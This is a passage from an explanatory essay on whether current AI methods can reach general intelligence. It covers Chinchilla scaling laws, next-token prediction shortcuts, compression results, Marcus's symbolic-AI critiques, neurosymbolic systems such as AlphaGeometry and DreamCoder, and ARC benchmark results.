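Hoffmann and colleagues tested their ideas on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With the corrected constants, its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97, or 2.85 bits per token, the same uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. Training Chinchilla took the same amount of computation as training DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and far less data, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

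A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data would need about a hundred times the computation. The formula predicts a loss of 1.89, which is 0.09 lower than Chinchilla's. That improvement is more than half of the 0.16 that unlimited scaling could remove.

It is less certain how far the formula holds. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted it to a different collection of web text and got different constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it forecasts the loss of larger runs poorly, and does worse as the gap in computation widens. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a replacement whose error was less than half as large when extrapolating to bigger models or more data on one large set of training runs. These results don't contradict the general decline in loss, but they make it risky to calculate the loss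 of a model thousands of times larger than any used to fit the formula.

### Does low loss require understanding?

Sutskever's detective novel also shows a weakness in the argument. If the book has 100,000 tokens at 2.85 bits each, encoding it takes 285,000 bits. A model that gives eight suspects equal probability needs 3 bits to encode the culprit's name, so solving the crime would save only about 0.001% of the total. Most of the loss comes from ordinary choices of wording, and a model can reach a very low average loss without being able to work out who is guilty.

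The usual reply is that once a model has mastered spelling, grammar and common phrases, it has to improve on harder tokens, and reasoning helps with many of these across millions of documents. This is plausible, and it explains how a drop of 0.09 could matter a great deal. But recalling memorised facts also lowers the loss, and a bit saved by recall counts the same as a bit saved by reasoning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the incentive because it rewards the final answer, which in the novel would be the culprit's name. That strengthens the case for pretraining plus post-training, but not for pretraining alone.

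A more serious objection is that a network may learn a shortcut that prevents it from learning the real solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a small puzzle to show this. Several separate paths lead out from a central point, for example:

- 5 → 2 → 9
- 5 → 7 → 4
- 5 → 1 → 8

The prompt contains all the links in random order, and the task is to find the path from 5 to 4. The answer is 5, 7, 4, which is easy to find by working backwards, since only 7 leads to 4 and only 5 leads to 7.

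During training, however, the network receives the correct earlier part of the answer whenever it predicts the next number. Given 5 and 7, it can find the link that starts at 7 and copy the 4. On longer paths, this trick predicts every number except the one straight after the centre. Once the network has learned the trick, only that number can still train it to look ahead, so it must learn the whole backward search from a single token, with no credit for getting part of the search right. If each of five steps could use any of ten operations, only one of the 100,000 possible combinations works.

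Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba networks, which have a different design, on up to 200,000 examples. The networks fitted their training data, but on new puzzles of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it was correct. But the networks could learn the task when the training answers ran backwards from the goal, so they were able to represent the solution, and ordinary next-token training had failed to find it.

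This result is a stronger objection than LeCun's, which is that errors accumulate. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of tokens, it has an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens. But as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, software that checks the output and backtracks could repair those mistakes. In their puzzle, the model never learned which first step was right, so backtracking would not recover a plan.

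The puzzle also shows how far a trained transformer can be from Solomonoff's ideal. A program that solves it by working backwards is short. If that program takes 2,000 bits, the total prediction loss of Solomonoff's predictor would exceed the program's by at most 2,000 bits, which is the loss from about 860 blind guesses among five paths. The trained networks were still guessing after 200,000 examples.

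*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the puzzle as a counterexample to the view that next-token prediction can learn any task. Later work narrows that conclusion. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had networks memorise the links of one fixed graph in their weights instead of reading them from the prompt. Ordinary next-token training then succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 points, with up to 100% accuracy on the first step of paths that had never appeared whole in training. The networks had given points on the same path similar vectors, so finding the first step took a single comparison instead of a long search. They still failed on the original version, with the links in the prompt.

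There are also ways to avoid the original failure. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) added a training objective about the order of later tokens, and its model perfectly solved puzzles with five paths of length five. This supports the view that neural networks are enough but need new training objectives. A chain of thought should also help, because writing the path backwards before answering turns the hard first step into several easy ones. The puzzle is therefore good evidence against relying on next-token prediction alone, but much weaker evidence against systems that have learned in post-training to write out their working.

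Researchers have to study a large model's internal representations directly to find out what it has learned from ordinary text, because neither the puzzle nor the loss can show this. That work belongs with the debate over world models.

### Does the learning transfer?

Delétang and colleagues tested whether models trained to predict text could compress other kinds of data. They cut photographs into small greyscale patches and speech recordings into short chunks, and fed both to the models as strings of bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

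| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general-purpose program | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, made for audio (short chunks) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its weights | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

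Chinchilla compressed images and sound better than the specialised programs did, although its training data was almost entirely text. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for it, 43.4% and 16.4%.) The small transformer more than doubled the size of the same files. Chinchilla's weights did not change during the test, so it must have learned the patterns in each chunk in context. This transfer is real but modest, since a predictor can save many bits on a photograph just by using the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

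The word "compression" can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. A receiver needs the model to decode the message, and Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. For one gigabyte of data, the model and compressed data together are 140 times the size of the original. Delétang and colleagues conclude that for any fixed amount of data, there is a model size beyond which a larger model increases this total.

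The penalty for counting the weights shrinks as the data grows. Chinchilla's weights are only 2.5% of the size of its training text, which came to roughly 5,600 gigabytes at four bytes a token. Sender and receiver could also train identical models as the data arrives, which would take a great deal of computation but require them to share only the training program. The size of the weights therefore does not refute the link between prediction and compression, but it does mean that the raw figures are not complete code lengths.

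*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public language models on tasks closer to what people mean by intelligence, using 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. It also measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, code and mathematics papers that it was unlikely to have seen in training. Average test scores rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits fell, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each of the three areas. The pattern held across models from different companies, with different designs and training data.

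That is strong evidence that better predictors are more useful, within limits. The correlation weakened considerably when the text did not match the task, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of general web pages. They left one family of models out of the mathematics analysis because it had probably seen the test questions. They also studied only models without post-training and tasks with short prompts, and they equated intelligence with average test scores. A linear fit to abilities these models already had does not show that lower loss will produce abilities none of them had, such as learning that lasts beyond a session.

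### Will the data and computation last?

With the corrected constants, a larger budget is best spent increasing parameters and text at about the same rate. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens, more than 140 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. If that continues, the ideal amount of text will double every year, which is faster than the amount people write is growing.

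Developers can stretch the supply of text by training on it several times or selecting it more carefully. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work finding that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the data is of higher quality. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly by training on data that AI systems generate themselves, through reinforcement learning and through agents acting in simulations or the real world. They may be right, but a model that learns from the results of its own actions is no longer just predicting human text. Anyone who relies on this reply is therefore arguing that pretraining plus post-training is enough, rather than larger pretraining alone.

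Outsiders cannot easily tell whether more pretraining was still improving models in 2026. Leading developers publish scores for finished systems but seldom the loss after pretraining, and the score of a system like GPT-6 Astra also reflects its post-training and harness. Some indirect evidence suggests that more text still helps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train some models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. This would be pointless if the extra text did not improve the models. In experiments by Nikhil Sardana and Jonathan Frankle, the loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter.

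Computation is less of a constraint than text. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, the hardware performance available for the same money grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together, these increase effective computation about tenfold a year. Part of that growth comes from changes to the method, so not all of it is scaling in the strict sense. They think the trend could last until the end of the decade, but that the current approach could also reach its limits by then.

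Even if the trend lasts, it is unclear how fast ability will grow. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If every equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective computation as the last, tenfold annual growth in effective computation brings one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to effective computation, it grows exponentially. Chinchilla's formula cannot be used to tell which is right, because it predicts loss, and nobody has an equally well-tested formula for turning loss into ability.

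## The argument that networks need symbols and rules

The compression argument assumes that a network will find the regularities in its training text. Critics have long objected that networks are bad at one kind of regularity, rules that hold for every case, including cases unlike any in training. For example, someone who knows how to add can add numbers they have never seen. These critics usually conclude that general intelligence needs symbols, which are discrete items, such as words or letters in algebra, that a system can combine and rearrange by rule. Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, describes the choice between symbols and brain-like networks as perhaps the most fundamental debate in AI for nearly 70 years.

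### Systematic thought

The classic version of the argument dates from 1988, when many psychologists were adopting small neural networks as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, pointed out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. A tourist who had memorised a phrase book might know either sentence without the other, but native speakers are never in that position. The argument runs as follows:

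1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, as the two sentences do.
3. The units of a neural network have no such parts, so a network could have either ability without the other.
4. Therefore the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought.

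Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same point about inference. One could build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", though no human mind has gaps like that.

McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* summarizes the dilemma that the argument poses for defenders of neural networks. Networks are an inadequate theory of the mind if they cannot explain systematicity, and they are no alternative to the symbolic theory if they explain it by implementing a symbolic system. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks that implement symbols in the way a computer's circuits run a program. Researchers soon proposed several networks as counterexamples, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether any met the challenge.

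The second half of the dilemma matters to a theory of the human mind but not to a company trying to build AGI, because current methods would have succeeded if training led a network to implement symbols. The argument therefore counts against current methods only if training cannot produce such a network, and Fodor and Pylyshyn did not show that it cannot. They expected gaps to be common because nothing in a network's design rules them out, but they accepted that one could build a network without them.

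They also argued that a conventional computer can use more memory without any change to its program, whereas giving a network more memory means adding units, which changes the network itself. This was true of the networks of 1988, but a chain of thought gives a transformer extra memory with the same weights, up to the limit of its context. A transformer also starts from the same vector for "John" in both sentences, so its inputs do have reusable parts.

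Language models still have some of the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models are more systematic with facts in the prompt, which they have little trouble reversing, than with facts memorised in training.

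### Rules with variables

Marcus developed his version of the argument in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He held that a mind needs operations over variables, structured representations of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, and a way to distinguish individuals from kinds. His best-known example of an operation over a variable is the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever it receives. Suppose a learner sees these pairs of binary numbers:

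- 0010 → 0010
- 0100 → 0100
- 1010 → 1010
- 1110 → 1110

After seeing examples in which four-digit binary numbers ending in 0 are each paired with themselves, people say that 1111 goes with 1111. A simple network trained on the same examples, with one input unit and one output unit per digit, outputs 1110. The training algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the input unit it comes from. Because the last input unit is always 0 in training, its weights never change, and the last output unit learns always to give 0. Each output unit has its own weights, so what the network learns about copying the first three digits doesn't carry over to the fourth.

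The network's answer fits the examples, since "copy three digits and write 0" explains them as well as "copy everything" does. People prefer the simpler rule, and Solomonoff's ideal predictor would give it more weight, but this network has no bias toward simpler rules.

The example is a sound criticism of that design, but transformers use the same weights at every position, so what they learn about copying in one place is available in others. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found attention operations that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, even in random sequences. In effect, training has produced an operation over a variable whose value can be any token with a well-trained vector. A token that never appeared in training could still cause the same failure as the unfamiliar 1.

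Distinguishing individuals from kinds means keeping track of facts about one particular thing. If a network represents objects only by their features, two identical mugs get the same representation, and the network cannot record that one of them is Anna's. A language model can keep the mugs apart while it reads about them, because each mention has its own position in the context. Facts stored in its weights are not separated this way and can get mixed up. Marcus says he warned in 2001 of the errors now called hallucinations, in which a model confidently states something false.

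### Tests of new combinations

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned these arguments into an experiment. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), they introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands, each with a correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice", for example, means JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which were then the standard design for language, and tested them in several ways:

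| What the test commands had in common | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random sample, similar to the training commands | over 99% |
| Longer action sequences than any in training | about 21% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on "jump" only by itself | about 1% |

The networks were trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", and had learned the meaning of "jump", but they could not carry out "jump twice". This is a failure of systematic generalization, the ability to apply a known rule to new combinations of familiar parts.

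Five years later, Lake and Baroni reported a network that passed. *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023) used an ordinary transformer and changed only its training. Each of 100,000 training episodes had its own small invented language, so the network couldn't reuse word meanings memorised from earlier episodes and had to work them out from a few examples before combining them. On a similar task with nonsense words and coloured circles, 25 people gave the systematic answer 81% of the time and the network 82%. A version adapted to SCAN got more than 99% of the "jump" combinations right.

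This refutes the claim that a neural network needs built-in symbols to generalize systematically to new combinations of words. But the same network failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences, so Marcus's point about going beyond the training range still holds for sequence length. The result also depended on training designed to reward systematic behaviour. Ordinary pretraining may provide something similar, though less directly, since documents constantly introduce new names and terms and then reuse them.

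### Word problems and puzzles

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) applied the same idea to large language models in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from a popular set of school mathematics questions into templates, then filled in new names and numbers to produce 50 versions of each. A model that has learned the rule should do equally well on all of them. Google's Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, fell from 87% on the original questions to an average of 79% on the new versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%. With 100 original questions, a score near 95% has a standard error of about two points, so the results are evidence of brittle rules in smaller models but not in GPT-4o.

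A second test added an irrelevant remark to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points. Even o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, lost 17.5 points. Models may have learned that every number in a school problem matters, which is usually true. That would explain the mistake, but it also supports the criticism that they were following the conventions of school problems instead of working out what the question meant.

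In June 2025 another Apple team published *The Illusion of Thinking*. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on moderately hard puzzles but not on easy ones, and both kinds failed on the hardest. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy had fallen to about zero by ten disks, and giving the models the algorithm hardly helped. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, though they had room for more.

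Marcus called the paper a knockout blow. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he repeats his conclusion that language models are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms". He also dismisses the most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, as an AI-generated joke full of errors. Two of its objections are nevertheless correct:

- **Output limits.** Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves. At roughly ten tokens a move, the answer would be about five times as long as the 64,000 tokens the models could write.
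- **Unsolvable puzzles.** Another of the puzzles involves ferrying pairs of people across a river. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, and the Apple team marked the models wrong for not finding one.

Neither objection explains the whole result. Solving the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reliably solve five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed a solvable river puzzle that takes 11. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the tests with these objections in mind. Models handled solvable river puzzles with more than 100 pairs but still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

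A model can know the rule for a puzzle and still usually fail long versions of it. If it gets 99% of its moves right, it will solve the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi about 8% of the time and the ten-disk version almost never. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave a small OpenAI model the strategy and asked for one move at a time, and their software chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The system solved 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Marcus can fairly reply that conventional code supplied the reliability, but that only supports adding such code around a model.

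Leading developers do not routinely publish scores on SCAN or GSM-Symbolic, so the evidence about 2026 models is mostly indirect. A system that solves nearly all the hardest FrontierMath problems can surely still solve a school exercise when the numbers are changed, but its FrontierMath score is weaker evidence of how often an irrelevant remark would mislead it.

One direct test from 2026 favours Marcus, though it used robot-control models, not the leading language models. He reports that Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University compared two such models with a hybrid that had a symbolic planner. The hybrid solved a three-block Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time, and the better robot model 34%. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had seen in training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and both robot models failed. The hybrid also used far less energy. But even at the same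 success rate per move, the better robot model would have solved four blocks only about 10% of the time, so much of its trouble was in carrying out the task at all, even with three blocks. Marcus concedes that the hybrid was purpose-built, whereas a general system would have to work out for itself what planner it needed.

### The record since 2018

Marcus has been publishing criticisms of deep learning for long enough that readers can check them against later developments. His *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) listed ten limits, eight of which concern symbols, knowledge or reliability.

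| Limit claimed in 2018 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Held for training, though models can pick up new tasks from a few examples in context |
| Transfers poorly to new problems | Failed as a general claim, since one model now does thousands of different tasks |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Failed in practice, since models write long programs with many nested parts |
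| Struggles with inferences that go beyond the text | Much weaker than in 2018, but too vague to settle |
| Is not transparent | Held |
| Is poorly integrated with prior knowledge | Partly failed, since pretraining supplies vast knowledge, but developers cannot insert a rule and be sure the model will obey it |
| Cannot be fully trusted | Held |
| Is hard to engineer with | Partly held, since developers surround models with checks but build widely used products from them |

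The claims that failed were about what networks can do, while those that held were mostly about how reliable and transparent networks are. This pattern continued after 2018. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus noted that users were posting examples of its ridiculous errors within hours.

Marcus's most famous claim, that deep learning is hitting a wall, is the hardest to judge. Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) opens with a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. Marcus was right that the forecast had failed. But if "hitting a wall" meant that progress was about to stop, later progress proved him wrong. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. Nobody has tested that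 claim, because developers have not relied on larger pretraining alone.

Marcus made a clearer prediction in July 2024, when he wrote in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out", though he added that it would not disappear completely. That prediction failed, since generative AI was still the centre of the industry more than two years later. By December 2025 he was calling language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), a description compatible with almost any rate of progress.

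Marcus's proposal has been more consistent than his forecasts. His 2018 Nautilus article *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* already called for combining deep learning with symbols, so it is unfair to say that he embraced hybrids only after networks succeeded. But it now takes less for a system to count as a hybrid.

### Where the symbols come from

Marcus now argues that the best systems are already neurosymbolic, meaning they combine neural networks with explicit symbols or rules. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked in March 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, nested 12 levels deep, and compares it to classical symbolic AI. He writes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not "because of scaling."

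Marcus is right if any conventional code around a network makes a system neurosymbolic, but the term then covers almost every system. A reply to the post pointed out that OpenAI had checked GPT-3's output with simple string matching. By that standard, GPT-3, which he has often criticized, was also neurosymbolic.

The number of branches in a file also cannot show why the product works well. Finding out requires changing the model and the surrounding code separately. A November 2026 column in Infobae reports the effect of each change on ARC-AGI-3 scores. Better models raised the best score with the same minimal harness from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 63.9% to 99.1% with a harness adapted to its memory features. As with Astra, this improvement came from better handling of memory, not from added rules of inference. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code,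 said that his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model. Apart from the visual interface, nearly all that remains concerns security, permissions and automatic checks.

According to The Decoder's *New review paper argues code is how AI agents think and act*, researchers from Illinois, Meta and Stanford distinguish the infrastructure that developers provide from the code an agent writes as it works. Marcus counts both as support for his view. But when a model writes a program to solve a puzzle, only the interpreter that runs it is built in. The model produces the symbols and rules itself, which it learned to do in training.

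ARC Prize said GPT-6 Astra's symbolic models of new environments were the most precise it had seen, and Chollet described a shorthand language that had emerged without anyone designing it, according to posts collected by Latent Space. Marcus responded in "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. He called Astra impressive and said it was "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product create and manipulate symbolic world models. He also called his assessment very tentative and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected it to work best where answers can be checked. He knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

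Astra supports Marcus's claim that capable systems benefit from symbols, but it raises a problem for his claim that deep learning cannot supply them. Jacob Browning and LeCun had argued for learned symbols in Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, which treats symbolic reasoning as the latest in a series of supposed barriers to deep learning. Sutton goes further. He told Nature, in an article republished by Scientific American, that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

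If Astra learned its symbols in training, engineers do not have to build symbols in, at least for tasks like these games. OpenAI has not published enough about the system to rule out hand-built components, as Marcus complained. Even if there are none, one success with learned symbols does not show that training will produce them wherever they are needed. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have precise abstractions. For other fields, it proposes writing down the concepts and relations and using them to generate training examples. People would then supply the symbols, but a neural network would still do the reasoning.

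The case for hand-written rules is strongest where a system must never break them. According to Infobae, OpenAI wanted a model to answer in an exact format in August 2024. Training alone achieved this 93% of the time on OpenAI's test, and adding a conventional rule that blocked any other output raised the figure to 100%. A company can likewise set a $500 refund limit in its payment software, where the model cannot override it. Such rules restrict what a network can output or do, which is no reason to think that its reasoning must also run on hand-written rules.

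## Program synthesis, neurosymbolic systems and the ARC tests

Program synthesis can find a system's rules by testing short programs against examples, so people do not have to write the rules by hand. A program that copies every digit will copy a 1 as well as a 0, so it avoids the failure in Marcus's example. The difficulty is the number of programs to test. With 50 basic operations, there are 6.25 million four-step programs and 312 million five-step ones. Most recent systems therefore add a neural network, and they differ in what the network does.

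### Three ways to combine networks and symbols

One approach builds logic into the network's training. DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, used an addition rule supplied by a person to learn to read handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being an 8, and gives the second 0.5 each for 5 and 6. If the label is 8, the addition rule leaves only 3 + 5, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Training raises this probability, so the network learns to recognise both digits although nobody labelled either one.

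A network can also write whole programs, which ordinary software then runs against the examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR, in which a language model writes and revises many candidate programs and then trains on its own attempts. SOAR needs neither a special programming language nor a set of human solutions.

In a guided search, symbolic software builds the solution and the network suggests where to look. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, works this way. It starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, and repeats three steps:

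1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks. A network estimates from each task's examples which operations are likely to help, and the search tries those first.
2. It looks for pieces that recur in the programs it has found. If defining a piece as a new operation makes the whole collection shorter, it adds the piece to its library.
3. It retrains the network on the tasks it has solved and on "dreams", which are extra problems made by running random programs from the library.

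On tasks about lists of numbers, DreamCoder first built a function that finds the largest number, then used it to build one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list with a short program that called the second function for each rank in turn. Finding the same program by blind search over the original operations would have taken far longer than the age of the universe. However, Ellis and colleagues chose the tasks and starting operations, and DreamCoder learned a separate library of functions for each kind of task.

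### Geometry and the mathematical olympiad

AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University published in January 2024, proves geometry theorems using a language model and a deduction engine. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry until nothing new follows. If the theorem is still unproved, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine runs again.

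In a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine gets stuck, and the model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. The two halves of the triangle are congruent because AB = AC, BD = CD, and they share the side AD. The angles at B and C are therefore equal. The engine produces every step of the proof, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

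Trinh and colleagues trained the model to make suggestions using 100 million artificial examples, which they generated by running the engine on random diagrams. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems. With the model's suggestions, it solved 25, close to the average for a human gold medallist.

In July 2024 DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, with AlphaProof handling algebra and number theory. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. A network proposes steps, a search explores them, and reinforcement learning makes the network more likely to propose steps that lead to a proof Lean accepts. A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI did better with proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

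| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points out of 42 | 28 | 35 |
| Points needed for gold | 29 | 35 |
| Form of the problems | Translated by people into formal language | Original wording |
| Form of the proofs | Checkable by software | Prose, marked by people |
| Time | Up to three days for one problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours, as for students |

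The 2025 results show that a system can solve olympiad problems without using a symbolic engine while it works on them. They do not show that prose is the better method, because the problems were different, the underlying models were a year newer, and neither Google nor OpenAI published enough about its training to rule out the use of formal checkers there. Hybrids had also improved, with the company Harmonic reporting gold-level results in 2025 using proofs in Lean. The lasting advantage of hybrids is that software can check their proofs with certainty. Olympiad graders marked Google's five prose solutions and three former medallists marked OpenAI's, which is practical for five proofs but not for thousands.

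### Chollet's argument

Chollet regards the olympiad medals as evidence about a particular kind of task. Chollet and colleagues hold that reasoning models are reliable where pretraining covered the subject well and where something can check the answers. Mathematics meets both conditions. Behind this is an argument that he has made since 2019, when he defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns:

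1. A system can perform a task by recalling or blending solutions that it absorbed in training, so skill at familiar tasks is no proof of intelligence.
2. General intelligence is the ability to handle tasks for which neither training nor a designer prepared the system.
3. Pretrained networks mostly retrieve and blend stored patterns.
4. Therefore larger pretraining adds skill without adding general intelligence.

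The conclusion rules out the first of the five claims about current methods, that larger pretraining alone is enough. Chollet goes further: he thinks a system has to assemble a new program for each new task when it meets the task. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* compares his proposed system to a human programmer, who adapts to new problems and keeps a growing library of reusable parts. Deep learning would guide the choice of which parts to try. If a network could narrow 50 operations to the five most likely at each step, a search for a four-step program would fall from 6.25 million candidates to 625.

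### A small ARC task

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test for this ability. Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In this invented example, 0 is an empty cell, the other digits are colours, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1 0 2 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 1 0 2 |
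| Second pair | 0 3 0 / 4 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 4 3 0 |
| Test | 5 0 0 / 7 0 6 / 0 0 0 | ? |

The first pair fits several rules, including "turn the grid upside down" and "let everything fall". Turning the second grid upside down would leave the 4 in the middle row, so only falling fits both pairs. In the test, the 5 and the 7 are in the same column and cannot both reach the bottom. Neither pair shows what happens then, but anyone who expects objects to be solid will stack them, which gives 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 7 0 6.

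ARC tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have by about the age of four. It includes simple counting, basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. The grids have up to 30 rows and columns, every task has a different rule, and a solver gets two attempts. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

For several years, plain symbolic search did better on ARC tasks than language models. The winner of the first contest in 2020 scored about 20% by brute-force search over hand-written operations. GPT-3 scored 0% that year, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

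Two methods changed this in 2024, and both adapt to each task while working on it. Test-time training, which briefly retrains a network on a task's examples before it answers, scored 53.5% in that year's contest. OpenAI's o3, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet called this a surprising and important advance and wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He also noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC tasks.

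ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but combined several rules in each task. People took about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first test. The best contest entry that year scored 24%, at $0.20 a task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81, and a scaffold from the company Poetiq, which had the model check and revise its answers, raised that to 54% at $31. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

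ARC Prize believes that developers trained their models on large numbers of ARC-like tasks, whether deliberately or not. Its technical report on the next test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), cites evidence from a test of Gemini 3. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. A private test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a model that has practised on millions of generated tasks may need little new reasoning to solve it.

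### How cheaply a small system can do it

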